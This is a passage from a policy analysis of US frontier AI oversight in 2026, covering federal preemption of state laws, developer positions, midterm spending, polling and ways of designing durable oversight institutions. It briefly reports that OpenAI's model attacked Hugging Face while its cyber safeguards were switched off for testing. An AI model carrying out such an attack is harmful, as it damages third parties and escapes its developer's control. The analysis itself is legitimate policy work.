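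The ban is unclear about which state laws it covers. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether a duty that California imposed in 2025 is "new". The ban also protects more companies than the federal duties cover. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, imposes duties only on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its ban protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A company with a biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could make it report a dangerous incident to officials.

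The bill would probably also displace New York's registration duty, leaving DIGIT with few obligations to administer and little reason to charge developers. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to large frontier developers and their verifiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*. The sponsors' summary of the July bill mentions neither the money nor the fees. A federal office that depends on yearly appropriations could therefore replace a state office funded by the industry.

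### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer sells the same model in every state and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster use of AI. The group's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state.

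These are better arguments against the 131 laws as a whole than against the frontier laws. Most of the frontier duties fall on only a handful of large companies, and the three states share much of their wording. Deadlines for incident reports differ, but a developer can meet them all by meeting the shortest. National security is a stronger reason for a federal rule, because state officials generally cannot see classified information about weapons, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

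Opponents mostly object to losing the state rules if the federal one is weak or Congress fails to update it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft would turn the present minimum into a maximum. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze, and Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". The history of the 2023 order supports the opponents. If a federal law displaced the state rules, an administration that disliked the law could leave posts empty or decline to bring cases, and the states could not write replacements. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law would reduce that danger, but they could not issue the regulations or licences that much of the FRONTIER Act depends on.

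Trahan's November outline proposes "floor preemption" to meet this objection. A state could go further than the federal law but not do less, which is how Congress has long treated the minimum wage. Whether a state law goes further is harder to judge for AI than for wages. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is the same as the bill's, for example, but its definition of an incident is narrower, and its registration fee has no clear federal counterpart. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or clause by clause. A floor would also give the industry much less of the uniformity it wants.

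### The position in December 2026

No federal statute has displaced the state frontier laws, and the two newer laws are still due to take effect in January. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

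They will do so in a different Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Democrats will have about 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. A bill that keeps stronger state laws would need his signature after a year in which he tried to remove them, while one that overrides them would need Democratic votes. For now, the state laws will most likely remain.

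Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments. If those states pass frontier AI laws with different terms, the case for a single national rule will become stronger.

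## Who supports and who opposes mandatory oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that a federal law would constrain most, are now asking for one. Anthropic has favoured mandatory rules for years, and OpenAI joined it in September 2026. Meta and some of the biggest investors in AI want much lighter rules, and President Trump has made statements supporting each side. Most voters distrust AI, but it is less clear how much they care about overseeing its developers, or what they would give up for that oversight.

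### What the developers want

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five elements for a federal law in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the details:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also publish serious incidents.
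2. A government agency, or an outside body it authorises, would test models and audit developers. The authorities could stop a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Developers would admit independent evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees.
4. After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The agency could extend the wait.
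5. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could halt one that did not.

The waiting period has no counterpart in the three state laws. Amodei wants it in order to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and would keep developers liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had complied with that law. An earlier Anthropic draft bill, which leaked in September after the company gave it to a few congressional offices, gave states less room. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who defended narrow preemption on incident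 reporting and test disclosure but promised to rewrite the clause. Thezvi welcomes Amodei's November position on state laws but doubts that mandatory risk reports will achieve much. He notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy. A less willing company could treat the legal document as a formality.

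OpenAI has changed its position considerably. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In June 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models without the power to block them, and that federal law displace state laws on the same risks. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

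Six days later Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the first time the company has supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The Washington Examiner reported the same day that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing the bill's regulatory provisions. *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that by November Lehane also wanted ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. This position goes well beyond the June proposal.

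Google has been less specific. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, agreed with Amodei's September call for slower development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, has said Hassabis also supports an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under a government agency's oversight.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg telephoned Trump to oppose a possible AI regulatory agency, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Told Trump How He Felt About Possible AI Regulatory Agency* (Charles, 2026). *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that industry would have run both regulators then under discussion, and that all earlier proposals for binding reviews had become voluntary. Zuckerberg has since objected even to a voluntary 30-day government review. Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να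 γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* describes his alternative, in which developers would share unfinished models with the government during training and a company's own board would decide whether a model was safe to release. Officials would see the model earlier than under a release review, but only if the company kept cooperating.

Meta also plans to publish the weights of its models again, which gives it a particular reason to dislike rules that assume a developer controls its model. Nobody can suspend a model that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI wants a federal law to exempt open models and cover only a few companies.

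Smaller developers would owe little under the FRONTIER Act, but they worry about what happens as they grow. The newsletter writer amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, argues that if only a few organisations can assess models, a new company might run out of money while it waits. Only very large developers would need a licensed verifier, so the wait would not affect start-ups, but it could hurt a company that had just entered the top tier and was competing with OpenAI for the same three or four verifiers. amuseonx suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take their evidence to another assessor.

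Employees don't always agree with their companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work for AI developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown or a licensing law. But developers depend on a small number of skilled people, so their views carry weight with the companies.

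### Commercial motives and the charge of capture

A large developer can have good commercial reasons to want regulation. One federal standard is cheaper to follow than several state ones, and a law also binds competitors that might otherwise skip safety tests. The industry also needs public tolerance to keep building. Lehane told Axios in May that AI companies could be crushed by bad politics unless they shared the wealth they create (*Reimagining government + business + AI* (Axios, 2026)).

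Regulation can also keep rivals out, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 4% for one with $500 million.

Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least October 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the FINRA-style body a "DMV for AI" in August 2026, after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower development in September, Sacks told them to go ahead, saying their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In the same post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said they want to form a cartel, replace product liability with regulatory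 approval, and have friendly evaluators police their competitors.

Anthropic has partly taken the advice by delaying training of its next model for at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Product liability is a weak substitute for mandatory oversight when the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns.

Sacks's complaint about liability fits some proposals better than others. A law that displaced state rules and protected compliant companies from lawsuits would suit the leading developers well. Amodei's November proposal does neither. OpenAI's June blueprint asked for preemption and denied the tester any power to block a model, which makes it easier to suspect of self-interest. Meta's opposition also matches its interests, because it trails the leaders and would gain from releasing models quickly. Since every developer's position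 serves its own interests, legislators will learn more from the text of a bill than from its supporters' motives, especially from the provisions on who pays the assessors, whether a new assessor can get a licence, and whether the thresholds spare small companies.

### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration has been the AI industry's main protector, but for a few weeks it was also its harshest regulator. *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House official and published by Hyperdimensional, says that a draft executive order in late 2025 dismissed the catastrophic risks of AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". By June 2026 the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. The same writer calls this de facto licensing with unwritten requirements.

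The president's statements have moved back and forth since then. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Two weeks later he signed the accord with six companies, and in October he announced a task force on AI. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" if they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He seems willing to restrict particular models but not to accept general rules, which would limit his own discretion as well as the companies'. Vice President Vance has said the administration wants to "regulate smartly" but is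 uneasy that the leading companies are the ones asking for rules.

Party is a poor predictor of votes in Congress. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) found that Republican bills were more likely to regulate the models themselves, and Democratic ones to punish misuse such as deepfakes. One of the strictest bills, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department before release. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thinks disclosure and outside audits could pass quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them.

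Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which their summary defines as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or is capable enough to dominate humans. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Casar answered Amodei's November essay by writing that blog posts are nice but "laws are better". Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. A ban would still need well-funded overseers, because someone would have to decide whether a model met the definition of superintelligence, and today's models already outperform people at many tasks.

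### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political committees did most of the congressional election spending related to AI regulation. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight | Light federal rules in place of varying state laws |
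| Prominent backers | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Public First's spending alone would fund CAISI at its present level for six years. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a UA.News article retelling a CNBC analysis, gives lower figures from filings up to 20 October, with about $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards and $34 million for Leading the Future. Supporters of regulation are ahead in both counts.

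Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent about $8 million against him, while a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%. Money alone can't explain the result, since his side spent more. Other legislators may still have learned from the race that writing an AI law attracts a rich opponent.

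The industry also had setbacks. After OpenAI's employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. The network then spent over $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In Florida it spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

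The networks cannot be sorted simply into supporters and opponents of federal oversight. Leading the Future also supported Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's main Republican sponsor, in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). His bill would displace the state frontier laws, which suits donors who dislike having several sets of rules.

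Meta concentrated on the states, where campaigns are cheaper, and put $65 million into committees that back candidates friendly to AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. In Washington it spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Both sides spend on elections, although an advocate of regulation told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The money on both sides comes largely from people who build or invest in AI, and no donor of comparable size represents voters who want a stricter law than Anthropic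 wants.

### What voters say

Polls often show general distrust of AI. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey of registered voters, 52% said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it, while 32% said they should continue without a pause.

It is harder to measure how much priority voters give AI. In exit polling reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But days before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. These findings can both be true, because people may call AI important when asked about it directly but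 not name it unprompted. The exit question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about electricity bills could call them a major factor without having any view on model testing.

The ballot measures are also ambiguous evidence of support for mandatory AI oversight. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and the industry won only the one in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about utility bills, water and pollution. In CNBC's survey, 63% of voters said they would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of home. Blocking a data centre doesn't give anyone the right to inspect the models its owner trains elsewhere.

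Few polls ask what people would sacrifice for AI oversight. Gallup came closest in 2025, when it asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Four-fifths chose to keep the rules. But slower development is an abstract sacrifice, and the question did not mention higher taxes, more expensive products or a useful model arriving three months late. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters would defend an oversight budget against other demands for public money.

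### Whether incidents create lasting support

OpenAI's July disclosure that its model had attacked Hugging Face gave legislators a concrete example. Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act that week, but they had published a draft of the wider package in early June, so the attack cannot have prompted the bill. On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents.

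None of this became law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House soon left for the election campaign. Eleven bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package had cleared committee by then, but none had reached the floor. The attack had more effect on OpenAI than on Congress. Within two months, after further incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere, OpenAI dropped its resistance to binding rules.

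Earlier disasters suggest that an incident does most to help a law pass when a bill has already been drafted. Congress had debated a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed it in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which regulates company accounting, became law about eight months after Enron went bankrupt in 2001. But in 2012, about a decade after the scandal, Congress exempted many newly listed companies from one of the Act's main audit requirements for up to five years.

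Public concern after the Hugging Face attack lasted until November, although there were no patients who died or pensioners who lost their savings to keep the attack in the news. New incidents and the dispute over data centres probably sustained it. Democrats who won seats by criticising the technology industry now have a reason to act. A determined minority in the Senate can still block them, as a Leading the Future spokesman pointed out after the election.

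### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of mandatory oversight most often argue that it would help China. Sacks predicts that companies would wait years for approval, as they can for drugs and aircraft, and that China would win. Zuckerberg writes that any government action that slows American model releases could endanger American leadership while foreign models advance, according to Reporter.gr's *Το μανιφέστο του Μαρκ Ζάκερμπεργκ υπόσχεται να «σώσει» την Αμερική*. OpenAI made beating China central to its message in 2025 (*Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (Axios, 2025)).

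Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and would protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. He also wants the American and Chinese governments to coordinate on safety, and welcomes the hotline they have agreed to set up for reporting incidents. Sacks thinks China would be very unlikely to join a global agreement.

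Some oversight duties would help China more than others. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident takes staff time but need not delay a model. Rules on protecting weights may even preserve the American lead, since a thief who copies a model gets the benefit of the training run for almost nothing. A waiting period would help China more. If a 90-day wait delayed the next American model by the full 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, it would cut three months from the four-to-seven-month lead that the AI Security Institute found on cyber tasks, and a second wait could remove most of the rest. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Amodei's rule would restrict only the use of the new model to improve its successor, and the company could continue other research and sell the model in the meantime.

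China also regulates its own developers, who must register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch. Those rules largely concern political content and barely address catastrophic risk, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from staying within months of the frontier.

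## Designs that help oversight survive

Any oversight laws that Congress or more states pass in 2027 will have to keep working after voters have turned to something else. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after they passed, including tax simplification, airline deregulation and emissions trading. He argues that the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangements around a policy and changed the politics that had supported those arrangements.

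### How a law builds its own support

When a law hands out money, creates institutions and changes what people expect from the government, it affects the next fight over that law. Researchers call this policy feedback. Social Security, the American state pension, is a standard example. Workers began paying tax for it in 1937, but monthly pensions were not due to start until 1942. In 1939 Congress moved the start to 1940, yet supporters still feared for the programme in the mid-1940s, according to Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Congress made the pensions more generous in 1950. The programme helped turn older people into the country's most politically active age group, and few politicians now dare to cut it.

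AI oversight has no group of beneficiaries who will defend it as pensioners defend their pensions. Patashnik and Zelizer think reforms with thinly spread benefits can still last, usually because they change institutions or pay service providers who then defend them. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had shielded them from competition. Airlines reorganised to compete, and those that couldn't either merged or failed. Restoring the old rules would have required rebuilding both the agency and the industry.

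SB 53 mostly required the leading developers to do what they were already doing, so they have invested little that repeal would waste. Auditors and licensed verifiers would have more to lose from repeal. If Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act's verification came to employ several hundred people, those people would lobby against repeal, even if the audits never found any problems.

Most federal spending programmes survive their first ten years. Patashnik and Zelizer cite a study by the political scientists Berry, Burden and Howell, who found that a programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of those years, so roughly one in ten is gone after a decade. The risk is higher when the Congress in office differs in party from the one that created the programme. Patashnik and Zelizer also cite research showing that laws passed over more opposition are more likely to be amended later, which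 is a reason to value the House Science Committee's 29 to 0 vote for CAISI. However, a programme counts as surviving in these statistics even if it does very little.

### Dedicated money: the consumer finance bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. To protect the bureau from the yearly budget process, Congress let its director request money each quarter from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a cap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026), the cap was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for wage growth, and would have reached $823 million in fiscal 2025.

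Payday lenders and other firms sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, arguing that the Constitution requires both chambers of Congress to agree periodically on an agency's funding. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), holding that a law appropriates money if it identifies a source and a purpose, and that most appropriations need no time limit. Congress could therefore give an AI office standing funding too.

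The ruling left Congress free to reduce the amount. In 2025 Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee proposed a cap of 0%. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Budget bill includes huge cuts to CFPB budget* (2025) reports that the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, decided that this could not go into a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. A cap of 6.5% was allowed, and President Trump signed the bill containing it on 4 July. The limit for that year fell by 46%, to about $446 million.

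The administration then stopped asking for money. Justice Department lawyers argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and the Fed was making losses. A federal judge rejected this as "flawed reasoning" in December 2025, Banking Dive reported. In March 2026 a second judge ordered the bureau to keep requesting funds, with no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026).

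The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) still has an income, but it does much less with it. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026) that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40% of the staff left between January 2025 and July 2026. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* that a court order has put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director.

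Dedicated funding protected the bureau from a missed budget deadline and from legislators who would have given it nothing, but not from its own leadership. The design made that problem worse because the money arrives only when the director asks for it. A law for an AI office could make the transfer automatic. It could also require specific work, such as inspecting every large developer once a year, because a judge can enforce a specific statutory duty far more easily than a general duty to be vigorous.

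Standing funding reduces democratic control over an agency. The Congressional Research Service points out that yearly appropriations let elected officials review an agency's performance and redirect its work. With standing funding, they have to pass a new law to do that. The CFPB's formula also tracks wages rather than workload, which would suit an AI office badly if the number of covered models kept growing.

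### A fee-funded board: the audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron's collapse, as a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It gets most of its money from a fee on public companies and brokers, not from the audit firms it inspects. New York's arrangement for AI is less protective in this respect because developers pay for their own overseer.

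In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to fold the PCAOB into the SEC, and the parliamentarian blocked that as well, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. Opponents then worked through the SEC, which approves the board's budget. Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB* reports a cut from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 and a 52% cut in the chair's salary. Umesh's (2026) *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027. Automatic federal spending cuts also apply to the board, although taxpayers don't fund it. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* puts that reduction at $20.6 million for 2026.

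The budget cuts are modest, and the board can still inspect auditors, but its rules may change more. In June 2026 it proposed rescinding some of the quality-control standards it adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

In both cases the Senate's rules kept a narrow majority from using a budget bill to abolish the regulator or eliminate its funding. Legislators who want an AI office to last should therefore put its existence and powers in an ordinary statute, which opponents would usually need 60 Senate votes to repeal, though they should expect its income to remain easier to cut.

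### A visible charge: Australia's carbon price

From July 2012 several hundred of Australia's largest polluters paid A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. The Treasury expected this to cost the average household about A$9.90 a week. The government used more than half of the revenue for tax cuts and higher pensions and benefits, worth about A$10.10 a week to that household. In theory this gave millions of people a reason to defend the law. But the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014.

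The law had passed narrowly, against the opposition's votes, and Prime Minister Julia Gillard had promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. Households saw the cost in their electricity bills, while the compensation looked like any other tax cut. Abbott also promised to keep the tax cuts and pension increases. Voters could therefore get rid of the charge without losing the compensation, so the compensation did almost nothing to protect the policy.

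Other parts of the climate programme survived. Abbott's government tried to abolish a public lender for clean energy and an agency that funded renewable power, but the Senate refused. Closing them would have hurt their borrowers and grant recipients. A 2007 law that makes large companies report their emissions also stayed in force, and a later limit on industrial emissions relies on those reports.

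A charge on AI developers is less exposed to political attack than a carbon price because it would barely affect household bills. New York's $10.4 million comes to about 50 cents a year for each resident of the state, even if developers passed on all of it. A levy large enough to raise the price of chatbots would be easier to campaign against. Legislatures could keep charges and reporting duties in separate laws, so that a successful campaign against an "AI tax" would not also end incident reporting. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act instead puts New York's fee and registration duty together. The drawback of a charge that nobody notices is that voters can't judge whether oversight is worth what they pay for it.

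### Statutes and permanent offices

A statute protects oversight from a change of president or governor. The federal duty to report training runs rested on an executive order, so one signature ended it, while repealing SB 53 would take a vote in both chambers of California's legislature. The same protection makes mistakes harder to correct. California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and officials cannot widen it without a new law.

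An office set up by statute is harder to close, and its supporters can try to extend it. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the Act, with audits by state-licensed auditors, more power to examine how companies develop models and possibly limits on the computing resources they use. Policy feedback can also work against a law. Patashnik's later book *Countermobilization*, which SoRelle (2025) reviewed, examines reforms that provoked sustained resistance by threatening an established political balance. A state limit on computing power would threaten developers far more than a reporting duty does and give them a better argument for federal preemption.

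An office can exist in law with hardly any staff. New York's Act partly guards against this by requiring DIGIT to send its yearly report to the minority leaders of both chambers as well as to the governor. The party out of power would soon notice if the reports became empty or stopped. It could complain and cite the figures, though it could not make the governor hire anyone.

### Expiry dates and reviews

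A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It guards against rules that have become useless or oppressive but that nobody gets round to repealing. It also lets a small minority end a popular programme by blocking its renewal. In July 2023 the US House voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme that inspected anti-terrorism security at about 3,200 chemical sites. One senator objected to passing the bill quickly, the programme's legal authority lapsed, and the inspections stopped.

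Suppose supporters of an AI law have an 80% chance of winning each renewal, and the law expires every five years. The chance that it survives two deadlines is

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%,

compared with about 90% over ten years for the ordinary programmes in Berry, Burden and Howell's study. Companies can also bargain before each vote, as chemical makers do over expiring fees. H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI for only five years, accepts that risk.

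A review date is safer than an expiry date. The law could require an independent report every two years and a vote on its recommendations, while leaving existing duties in force if the legislature does nothing. Legislators could still ignore good advice, but the office would survive a missed deadline. Expiry dates are better suited to emergency orders and to preemption of state law, where a lapse would return powers to the states.

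### Accepting equivalent federal rules

Even if Congress does not expressly displace state laws, a court may find that a federal law displaces them by implication because it conflicts with them. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) suggests that clauses that let states designate an equivalent federal rule for developers to follow may reduce that risk. These clauses cover only incident reports in California and New York, but also cover frameworks and audits in Illinois.

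New York's version includes two useful protections. A developer that breaks the designated federal rule also violates the New York Act, so the state's attorney general could still seek a penalty from a large developer even if federal officials had stopped enforcing the rule. And if a later administration weakened the rule until it no longer qualified, DIGIT "shall revoke" the designation under the New York State Senate text. Developers would then have to follow the state's procedure again, without a vote by the state legislature.

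The clause leaves a lot to officials, who would decide what counts as "substantially equivalent" and could designate a guidance document that a federal agency can easily withdraw. It also offers no protection from an express ban such as the one in the FRONTIER Act. But it weakens one argument for such a ban, because a developer that complies with a good federal rule need not follow a different state one.

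### Several jurisdictions at once

If several governments impose similar duties, one of them can repeal or neglect its law without ending oversight. As the CFPB withdrew, state attorneys general and banking agencies stepped up enforcement and hired some of its former staff, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*. They could not replace all of the bureau's work. GAO found that it had also pulled out of joint examinations and enforcement work with the states, which had relied on its help.

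One federal statute could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois together. If each law had a 20% chance of being lost over ten years, the chance of losing all three would be under 1% if the risks were independent, but this shared risk makes it higher. The EU's law is a better backup against a federal statute, since Congress cannot repeal it and American developers want to sell in Europe. But European officials cannot act for Americans, and the AI Office may also change its priorities.

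Overlapping requirements take up companies' time. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) criticizes duplicate filings and slightly different duties for the same risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replies that California and New York have converged enough that developers do not yet face the large extra burden that supporters of preemption predicted. Carnegie's argument is more convincing for now. A company that sends one quarterly summary to three agencies makes twelve filings a year instead of four, but most of the work goes into the first copy each quarter. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core features.

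#### Sharing confidential reports

The states would get more from this overlap if they could see one another's reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. The models in the Hugging Face attack, for example, were mostly copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against high-risk cyber activity for testing.

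The RAISE Act already allows this sharing. Officials in a state with no frontier law could use the reports to prepare for a threat to their hospitals or power grid. A second office might also notice a pattern that an understaffed DIGIT had missed. Sharing would create some policy feedback, because those officials would lose a source of warnings if New York repealed its Act.

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a report may describe a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. New York's exemption from public-records requests does not bind another state. DIGIT would need written agreements on access and storage, and should hold back technical details a recipient doesn't need. It could share a warning immediately and the full report later. Because the Act leaves sharing to DIGIT's discretion, a new superintendent could stop sharing without explaining why.

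### Keeping the office and changing the rules

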